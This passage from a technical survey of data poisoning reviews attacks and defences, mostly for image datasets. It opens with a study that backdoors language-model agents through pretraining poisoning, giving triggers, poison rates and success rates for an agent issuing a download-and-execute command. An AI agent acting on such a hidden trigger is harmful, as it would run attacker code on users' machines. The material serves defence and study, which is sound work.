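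Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the victim's machine. The table gives the percentage of test requests for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

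| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability. The poison that produced these figures reads like ordinary technical writing. One document is a note about a software change that mentions the rule in passing, so a filter that looks for gibberish or copied conversations would not catch it.

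This attack used 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million, about 240 times as many as the earlier attack's 250 documents contain. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model with a two-hundredth of that amount. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed for this harder behaviour stays constant as datasets grow. It does show that larger models learned the backdoor more readily from the same poisoned data.

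An attacker who wants to make a language model worse in general still has to think in shares. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean models. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts clean text badly. For a poison rate π they found roughly

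Δ ≈ Cπᵃ,

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. A simple argument predicts that a = 2. A little poison should shift the model's parameters by an amount proportional to π, and because the clean model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley of error, the error should rise with the square of the shift. Halving the poison would then quarter the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples in language data break the smoothness argument. Whatever the exponent, the same number of bad documents does less general damage in a larger collection, which fits the finding that availability attacks on images have to alter most of a dataset.

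### Testing whole images with a simple classifier

A defender with a suspect image dataset and no clean copy can look for class-wise patterns, because these make the images too easy to classify. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. It does badly on ordinary photographs. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained one on clean CIFAR-10, and it classified only 46.53 per cent of its training images correctly.

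They then added a random pattern to each class, moving every pixel value up or down by 8, and used the patterns as the weights of a classifier. It got 49,963 of the 50,000 images right.

A defender can detect a known pattern by multiplying each of a picture's pixel values by the corresponding value in the pattern and adding up the results. If the pattern has 3,072 values, each 8 levels up or down, it contributes 3,072 × 8² = 196,608 to the total. The photograph underneath also contributes, but its values are unrelated to the pattern's ups and downs, so the products mostly cancel. If the defender first subtracts each picture's average brightness, and the remaining pixel values are typically about 60 levels from zero, the photograph typically contributes about 8 × 60 × √3072 ≈ 27,000, which is too little to hide the pattern.

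A real defender doesn't know the patterns, so this result shows only that the classes can be separated. To detect poison, Zhu and colleagues train a simple network on the suspect data and treat the dataset as poisoned if the network classifies more than 70 per cent of its training images correctly. The network is either linear or has two layers, because a three-layer network would fit clean photographs too well for the test to distinguish them from poisoned ones. They report that the test detected all the major kinds of unlearnable examples on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes.

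They also prove that random class patterns make a dataset linearly separable with a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

Here N is the number of images, C the number of classes, d the number of values in an image, and ε the perturbation limit on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the formula gives a number far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, it gives a guarantee only when the images reach about 290 by 290 pixels. For small images, the evidence for the test comes from the experiments.

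The test also needs a high poison rate. As a rough guide, suppose that the simple classifier gets every poisoned image right and 46.53 per cent of the clean ones:

| Poison rate π | Expected training accuracy | Above the 70 per cent threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49% | No |
| 0.25 | 60% | No |
| 0.5 | 73% | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | Yes |

The test's threshold corresponds to about 44 per cent of the images being altered. Trainwreck has to alter at least half of the images to do moderate damage, so the test should detect it if its patterns are as separable as random ones. The test would miss a backdoor in 5 per cent of the images.

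Some clean datasets would fail the test. A linear classifier gets over 90 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits right, so a threshold of 70 per cent would wrongly flag any collection of them. The defender therefore needs to know roughly how a clean dataset of the same kind scores. They should also switch off data augmentation during the test. With strong augmentation, a two-layer network's accuracy was 35.20 per cent on one poisoned version of CIFAR-10 and 27.41 per cent on the clean images, both far below the threshold, so the test would miss the poisoning.

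Zhu and colleagues' second test changes the brightness of the images. The defender sets some images aside, adds half of the pixel range to every value in the others, trains an ordinary network on the brightened images, and measures its accuracy on the images set aside. A shift this large ruins most of what a network learns from photographs, but a fine pattern survives because the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same. High accuracy therefore suggests that the images are poisoned. In tests on five kinds of poison, networks kept at least 90.8 per cent accuracy on poisoned images after a shift of half the range in either direction.

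### Removing a pattern by projection

The weights of a linear classifier can also help to remove the poison. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* presents a method called orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the suspect images and their labels. The weights for each class form a grid the size of an image, which approximates the class's pattern.
2. Convert the ten grids into ten directions at right angles to each other, using a standard calculation called QR decomposition. Write Q for the result.
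3. Subtract from each image X the part that lies along those directions: X′ = X − QQᵀX.
4. Train the real model on the new images.

In the three-pixel cat example, suppose the classifier has found the pattern +8, −8, +3 exactly. The poisoned cat, 128, 56, 203, contains 8.65 times this pattern, and the clean cat, 120, 64, 200, contains 7.65 times it. Subtracting these amounts leaves both versions at 58.8, 125.2, 177.1. This removes the poison, but also the part of the original photograph that happened to resemble it. That loss is large with only three pixels, but in CIFAR-10 the method removes only ten directions out of 3,072.

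The classifier's weights also capture real differences between classes, such as the blue background behind most ships, and the projection removes some of those too. Networks could still learn from the projected versions of class-wise unlearnable datasets published in 2021 and 2023. The method often recovered more accuracy than adversarial training and used a fraction of the computation, though neither matched the accuracy of training on clean data.

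### Perturbations that a linear classifier cannot separate

Projection can remove little when the images of a class don't share a pattern that a linear classifier can find. Autoregressive perturbations are the known example. The attacker starts with random values and calculates each further value from its neighbours by a fixed rule. Images of the same class share the rule but not the resulting pattern.

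*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports that a linear model reached 39.58 per cent accuracy when trained on autoregressive perturbations alone, and 53.88 per cent when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations are thus harder to separate linearly than ordinary photographs. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' measurements, a network trained on images with these perturbations classified only 13.63 per cent of clean images correctly. This is a counterexample to other researchers' suggestion that perturbations must be linearly separable to do this kind of damage.

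The researchers obtained the 39.58 per cent figure after subtracting the clean originals, so it does not directly show how whole perturbed images would score. A defender who has the originals can compare the files, but one whose reference copy is already poisoned can only test whole images. The brightness test still works on whole images for this attack, with accuracies of 99.82 and 90.96 per cent for the two directions of shift.

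The two papers' figures for clean CIFAR-10, 46.53 and 53.88 per cent, differ because training a linear model doesn't always find the best weights. The 70 per cent threshold therefore has a smaller safety margin than the lower figure suggests.

### Following each image through training

Other detectors look for a poisoned minority, which makes them more useful against backdoors. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Telltale, designed for companies that buy data from many contributors and have no clean set to start from. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its error on every item after each pass. A model that learns a backdoor is in effect learning two tasks, so its error on poisoned items should rise and fall differently from its error on clean ones.

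The two sets of curves overlap so much that the difference is hard to see directly. Telltale discards the early part of each curve, before the model settles down, and converts the rest into a spectrum, which shows how much of the variation is fast and how much is slow. A clustering program then groups similar spectra, without needing the number of groups in advance. Clean data should form only one group, so Telltale treats items outside the main group as poisoned.

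Gao and colleagues report that Telltale found at least 95.52 per cent of the poisoned items in every test and wrongly flagged at most 0.61 per cent of the clean ones. The tests covered images, sound and text, and included a clean-label backdoor that defeated an earlier detector. At those worst-case rates, a defender with 500 poisoned images among 50,000 would find about 478 of them and wrongly flag about 302 clean ones. With only 50 poisoned images, 86 per cent of the flagged images would be clean. Deleting them all would remove little clean data, but with so many false positives the flags would be weak evidence for accusing a supplier.

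Telltale depends on a clean majority, so it should do badly if an attacker has perturbed every image, because there would be no separate group to find. The simple-classifier test does well in that case.

### Whether people can certify a clean set

The obvious alternative is to have people inspect the data before it becomes the reference. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Meta-Sift* with 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 versions of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10 per cent of the images in each version with a different attack, and gave each version to three people. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

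| What the attack changed | Poisoned images the annotators missed |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.3% |
| Images and labels | 10.8% |
| Images only | Over 86% |

Marking images at random at the poison rate would miss about 90 per cent of the poisoned ones, so the annotators did barely better than chance against attacks that changed only the image. They also flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean images as poisoned. If that false-alarm rate held for each kind of attack, inspection would reduce the poisoned share of a set from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent for attacks that changed only the image, and to about 1 per cent for attacks that changed only labels. The study used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger ones.

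A few missed images matter because many other defences start from a small trusted set. Zeng and colleagues put poisoned images into the trusted sets of five such defences:

| Defence and what it does | Poisoned images in the trusted set | Result with a clean trusted set | Result with the poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
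| MNTD: recognises backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.92 (50 is guessing) | 62.78 |
| I-BAU: removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse: removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
| MW-Net: trains despite false labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% |

According to their summary, performance collapses when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set is poisoned, and later work repeats this for all five defences. But only I-BAU failed below 1 per cent. Two others failed at 1 per cent and Neural Cleanse at 3 per cent, while MW-Net did better than no defence at all (69.99 per cent accuracy) even with a fifth of its trusted set mislabelled. The practical conclusion still holds for most of the defences, because if 1 per cent of a dataset is poisoned, 100 images drawn at random are all clean only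 37 per cent of the time.

Standard outlier-detection programs did not solve the problem. One selected the 100 images it ranked safest in a class targeted by a clean-label backdoor, and all 100 were poisoned. A random selection would have included 90 clean images on average.

### Finding clean or poisoned examples automatically

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean subset by splitting the dataset. A model trained on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, so the best split is the one where a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other. Because trying every split is impossible, Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights during a short training run, repeats this from several random starts, and keeps the images with the highest combined weights. In their tests against a wide range of attacks, every image it kept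 was clean. The method assumes that most images are clean, so it does not help against Trainwreck at a poison rate of 1.

Choosing a thousand clean images is easier than finding all the poisoned ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used Meta-Sift's ranking to remove suspect images instead of selecting clean ones. They deleted the 1,000 images ranked least likely to be clean from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, but on average these included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images.

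SAGE, Han and colleagues' own detector, starts from a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10 they used 22, made up of two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, supplies learned features for every image. SAGE then compares each unchecked image i with each confirmed example j and calculates

score of i = Σ e^(τ·s(i, j)) g(j) / Σ e^(τ·s(i, j)).

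Here s is the similarity between the two images, which is 1 for a perfect match. g is 1 for a confirmed poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how heavily the score favours the closest examples. The defender removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 to the two poisoned examples and 0.5 to each of the 20 clean ones. It scores 0.76 with τ = 13, so the defender removes it, but only 0.20 with τ = 3.5, so the defender keeps it. Han and colleagues report both values of τ in different appendix tables, for what seems to be the same setup, so anyone repeating the work should check which one Han and colleagues used.

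The main tests of SAGE used three attacks that make a classifier mislabel one chosen image and need no trigger. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned images on average, depending on the attack and its strength. It removed between 769 and 995 images in all, of which 35 to 51 per cent were clean. It reduced the attacks' success rate from between 15 and 100 per cent of trials without a defence to at most 5 per cent.

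SAGE was less effective in other tests. Against four clean-label backdoors, it cut the attack success rate from 91 to 13 per cent in the best case but only from 94 to 46 per cent in the worst. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images. It also removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, instead of about 200, when its clean examples were not spread evenly over the classes.

SAGE needs someone to confirm two poisoned images, and the annotator study suggests that this is difficult. If 1 per cent of a dataset's images are perturbed, a person who misses 86 per cent of them would have to look at about 1,400 images to notice two. At the annotators' error rate, that person would also flag about 130 clean images and have no easy way to tell which two flags were right. An expert would need other evidence, such as a log of the files an intruder uploaded. Han and colleagues did not test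 what happens when one of the "clean" examples is poisoned, or when an attacker makes the poisoned images unlike each other.

### Backdoors that reach every class

Most backdoors make a model assign images to a single class. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built one that can make a model assign an image to any class the attacker chooses. The attacker uses a different trigger for each class, so the attack is not a universal perturbation. Each trigger is a small black-and-white grid in the corner of the image that represents a 30-digit binary code. Classes that look alike get similar codes, so what the model learns about one trigger helps it learn the others.

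Schneider and colleagues altered 2,000 images in ImageNet's training set, about two for each of its 1,000 classes and 0.16 per cent of the total. The trigger then produced the chosen class 80.1 per cent of the time. When the triggers were unrelated random grids for each class, altering the same number of images produced the chosen class only 0.1 per cent of the time. In another test, the attack succeeded over 70 per cent of the time against a class with only one poisoned image, once the attacker had poisoned enough images in other classes. Inspecting only the most important classes would therefore not protect them.

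In contrast to the language-model result, a fixed number of poisoned images was less effective in larger datasets. With 12,000 altered images, the attack's success rate was 99.73 per cent for 2,000 classes, 91.75 per cent for 4,000 and 47.31 per cent for 6,000. The larger datasets had both more classes to attack and more clean images, so the comparison can't show which of the two weakened the backdoor.

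The researchers tried four defences that repair a finished model. They gave the defences that needed clean images about 12,800 of them, or 1 per cent of the training set. The best defence lowered the success rate of the backdoor made with 2,000 images from 80.1 to 70.1 per cent, and none lowered the success rate of stronger versions by more than one point. Removing the backdoor completely took about 512,000 clean images, or 40 per cent of the dataset. A defender whose reference copy may be poisoned is unlikely to have that many.

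The newer detectors have not been clearly shown to detect this attack. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against it. Gao and colleagues report success against "universal" backdoors, but they use the word for a trigger that works on pictures of any class, even if it always produces the same answer.

Inspection is more likely to work here than against faint perturbations, because the grid is visible and the altered images carry false labels. Zeng and colleagues' annotators missed only 10.8 per cent of poisoned images of this general kind. If people did equally well on ImageNet, they would miss about 216 of the 2,000 poisoned images among its 1.28 million. Checking every image for ten seconds would take roughly 3,600 hours.

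## Restoring or cleaning the data after a check fails

When a hash check fails, the defender doesn't yet know whether somebody poisoned the dataset or a colleague re-saved a folder. Zahálka explains how to detect his attack but not what to do next. A sensible order is:

1. Stop every training run that uses the dataset, and pause synchronisation and the automatic deletion of backups.
2. Copy the altered files, the manifest and the access logs to write-once storage.
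3. Rule out harmless causes, such as re-encoding or a new decoder.
4. Find out which files, labels and programs changed, and when.
5. Block the intruder's way in, then restore the files from the reference copy.
6. Check everything again against the signed manifest.
7. Retrain from a model state saved before the tampering.

Restoring the data overwrites the altered files, so the defender copies them first. Subtracting the reference images from the altered ones gives the attacker's pattern, which the defender can look for in other datasets on the same server. The altered files can also serve as the confirmed poisoned examples that detectors such as SAGE need.

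Nightly backups help the defender find out when the files were changed. With 30 backups, the defender can check the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. This takes at most five checks, provided the intruder never changed the files back. Every model trained since the last clean backup is suspect, including any already in use.

### Why clean data does not repair a trained model

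Training changes a model's parameters a little at each step:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the error on the current batch).

Restoring the files changes the data used in the next training run, but not the parameters of a finished model. Training adjusts those parameters in steps, using the gradient, which shows how each parameter affects the error, and the learning rate η, which sets the step size. If a quarter of the images are poisoned, practically every batch of 128 contains some, so each later step starts from parameters that the poison has already shifted.

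Many teams save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, after each epoch. If an intruder altered the training files after epoch 12 of a 30-epoch run, the team can restore the files and continue from the epoch 12 checkpoint, which avoids repeating the first 40 per cent of the training. The team should first check that the checkpoint's hash matches the one recorded when they saved it, because an intruder who could alter the dataset may also have been able to alter the checkpoints. Without a recorded hash, it is safer to restart from scratch or from a fresh copy of a trusted pretrained model.

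Keeping most of the damaged model and retraining only its last layer saves computation but is unreliable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* tried this with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. A network first trained on Huang and colleagues' class-wise patterns reached a best accuracy of 34.09 per cent, slightly below the 35.97 per cent from a network whose other layers had random, untrained parameters. A network first trained on one kind of sample-wise perturbation reached 69.99 per cent, so the damage to the earlier layers depends heavily on the attack.

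### Whether unlearning removes the poison

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain items had never been in its training data, using much less computation than retraining. Most research on it concerns requests to delete personal data, but a defender who knows which files were poisoned could use the same methods.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned items and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison. The table shows some of their results for an availability attack that altered 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

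| Treatment | Accuracy on clean test images, in per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62 |
| Retraining without the poisoned images | 89.24 |
| Continuing to train on the clean images | 86.69 |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" model from the old one | 84.15 |
| Continuing to train only the last layers | 63.80 |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.26 |
| Reversing the training steps for the poisoned images | 10 |

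Continuing to train on clean images came within three points of retraining. But it typically failed against targeted attacks, even when the model's ordinary accuracy looked good. A defender who checked only accuracy could therefore put back into use a model that still misclassified the attacker's chosen picture.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test for traces that do not affect accuracy. They added random noise ξ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they took the clean version of each image and calculated the gradient g, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the model's error. They then measured how closely g lined up with the noise:

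I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖).

Here ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If no trace of the noise remains in the model, I averages about zero over many images. A higher average means that some influence remains. Most of the unlearning methods did well on a standard privacy test but left traces that this measure detected.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning works poorly against poisoning, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned images shift the parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing the shift takes more steps than the budget allows. The shift is also nearly at right angles to the direction in which clean images push the model, so further training on clean images does little to reverse it. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they still conclude that unlearning offers limited benefit over retraining.

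*MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning depends on the type and setting of the attack. In its tests with false labels on CIFAR-10, one method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000. An attacker may also be able to slow unlearning and so remove its main advantage, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed for some methods.

Unlearning may be more useful when the defender has found only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining without the known poisoned items fails in this case, because the remaining ones plant the backdoor again. Their method works from an incomplete list and lowered accuracy by 1.41 per cent on average, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method they built on. If the defender has a full manifest made before the attack, they can identify every altered file, and retraining is the safer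 choice.

### If 12,500 of 50,000 files fail

Suppose 12,500 of CIFAR-10's training images no longer match the manifest, with exactly 1,250 in each of the ten classes. If a fault had damaged a quarter of the files at random, the count for each class would typically differ from 1,250 by about 29. Equal counts suggest that a program altered a fixed share of each class, as Trainwreck does.

The defender can restore the altered files, drop them or train on them. Huang and colleagues' results are a rough guide to how the last two options affect accuracy. They perturbed 20 and 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 with class-wise patterns, and trained ResNet-18 on either all the images or only the clean ones. With 20 per cent perturbed, accuracy was 94.24 per cent after training on all the images and 93.75 per cent after training on only the clean ones. With 40 per cent perturbed, the figures were 92.99 and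 92.56 per cent. The estimates below assume that accuracy changes linearly between those points.

| Choice | What it needs | Images used | Estimated accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | A clean copy of the 12,500 files | 50,000 | 95.0% | Keeping a protected copy, and copying back about 38 megabytes |
| Drop | The manifest, to identify the altered files | 37,500 | 93.5% | A quarter of the images |
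| Train on them | Nothing | 50,000 | 93.9% | Any backdoor in the files remains |

Restoring the files is clearly best if a clean copy exists. Without one, training on the altered files seems to give slightly better accuracy than dropping them, but the difference is small and the comparison used patterns other than Trainwreck's. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this choice, because a few hundred of the 12,500 files might contain a backdoor that would barely affect it. Dropping them all is therefore worth losing half a percentage point of accuracy.

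Dropping the altered files does little harm here because they are spread evenly across the classes. If the intruder had altered every image in two classes and half of those in a third, dropping the same number of files would leave the model with no examples of the first two. The defender would then have to collect and label new images for those classes.

Dropping only some of an attacker's files can do more harm than keeping them all. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attack in which someone adds a set of images that together have little effect, then asks for some to be removed. When the victim retrains without those, the remaining images make the model misclassify a chosen picture. A manifest does not help if the attacker contributed all the images before the defender made it. If a contributor the defender has reason to distrust asks for part of a batch to be deleted, it is safer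 to drop everything they supplied.

### Weakening a pattern with JPEG compression or greyscale

A defender with neither a clean copy nor an earlier manifest can't tell which files to drop. They can still process every image to weaken any poisoning pattern it may contain, for example by applying orthogonal projection, compressing it or converting it to greyscale.

JPEG compression weakens fine patterns by rounding the strengths of the waves that make up each block of the image. At quality 10, a very low setting, the standard table for brightness sets the rounding steps to 50 or more. A random pattern that raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by 8 changes each strength by about 8. If a wave is absent from the original photograph, rounding removes what the pattern added, because 8 is less than half a step.

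A smooth pattern is more likely to survive compression. Brightening a whole block by 8 grey levels adds 64 to the strength of only one wave, the one for average brightness, and compression rounds that strength to a multiple of 80. In about four cases out of five, the rounded strength moves up to the next multiple, which makes the block 10 grey levels brighter. An attacker who expects compression therefore has a reason to use smooth patterns.

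*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) measured how compression affects perturbations designed to disrupt image generators. Before compression, most pixel changes were close to the upper or lower limit. Afterwards, the changes formed a bell curve centred at or near zero. Compression weakened the perturbations but did not restore the original pixels.

Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with a weighted average, usually

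0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted average. If an attacker raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, this average changes by only 0.04, which disappears when the software rounds it to a whole number. If the attacker raises all three colours by 8, the average also rises by 8 and the conversion does not help. Greyscale also discards colour information that a classifier may need to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

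*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested greyscale conversion and JPEG compression against 12 kinds of perturbation. Using the better treatment for each kind restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to an average of 81.73 per cent. That is still about 13 points below ordinary training on clean images, partly because compression removes useful detail along with the perturbation. Of the perturbations designed to survive these treatments, one withstood greyscale but none fully withstood JPEG compression.

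### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training leaves the stored images alone and changes how the model learns from them. It looks for

min over θ of the average over all images of [ max over Δ of L(x + Δ, y) ], with no value of Δ larger than a set limit.

Δ maximises the error that Huang and colleagues' perturbations minimise. If the limit is at least as large as the attacker's ε, Δ can cancel the pattern exactly, so the model cannot rely on it. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* tested this on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

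| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 87.16 |
| Class-wise, Huang and colleagues' noise | 14.49 | 85.56 |
| Class-wise, random noise | 10.03 | 86.36 |
| Class-wise, four plain squares | 10.32 | 85.74 |
| Class-wise, one changed pixel | 15.35 | 11.77 |
| Sample-wise, designed to survive adversarial training | 26.86 | 87.07 |

The four-squares pattern is smooth enough that JPEG compression might leave much of it in place, but adversarial training worked well against it. The one-pixel pattern survived because it changes the pixel by far more than 8, so Δ cannot cancel it. Orthogonal projection worked much better on that pattern, with 87.94 per cent. The perturbations in the last row were meant to resist adversarial training and had done so in earlier work, but different training settings overcame them.

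Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by about seven points. It also needs roughly four times as much computation here, because the program takes three extra steps to find Δ for each batch. Against Huang and colleagues' class-wise noise, adversarial training is worthwhile only when nearly all the images are perturbed. If even a fifth are clean, ordinary training does about as well as adversarial training on entirely clean data. If only a quarter of the images were altered, adversarial training would reduce accuracy more than the poison would.

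These results date from 2023 and are a poor guide to newer attacks such as Yu and Sakuma's, which largely withstood adversarial training.

### Redrawing the images

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to each picture, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* mentions this as an existing remedy for class-wise patterns, but describes orthogonal projection as simpler and needing less computation.

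The added noise alone does not hide a pattern that many images share. A classifier that has learned the pattern adds up evidence from the whole image, so random noise mostly cancels out, as does the photograph's own content. Purification works only if the diffusion model then replaces the pattern with ordinary picture detail. The model should be trained on clean data, because one trained on the poisoned images might learn to reproduce the pattern. An attacker could try to design a pattern that resembles natural texture, which the model might keep.

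In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues present a newer tool that identifies perturbed images and removes the perturbations. They designed it to defeat schemes that protect pictures from image generators, so its success against those schemes does not show how accurate a classifier trained on the cleaned pictures would be.

### Treatments for backdoors

Treatments that restore accuracy may leave a backdoor in place, especially if its trigger is a large change to a few pixels. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to this problem. Their method splits each batch in two and perturbs one part to make the model misclassify the other, as a targeted attacker would. It then trains the model on both parts with the labels unchanged. To save time, it computes each set of perturbations in five steps instead of the original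 attack's 250. The method needs no clean images, but the defender has to guess how large the attacker's changes are.

Another option is to drop every suspicious image and retrain. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, planted several backdoors in the same dataset and found that existing defences missed many of them. Like Telltale, their method tracks the model's error on each image during training, but it compares each image's error curve with those of 250 images known to be clean. It discards the 40 per cent of images whose curves differ most. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors then worked 7.98 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64.48 per cent under the other defences.

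About 8 per cent of those CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so at least four-fifths of the discarded images were clean.
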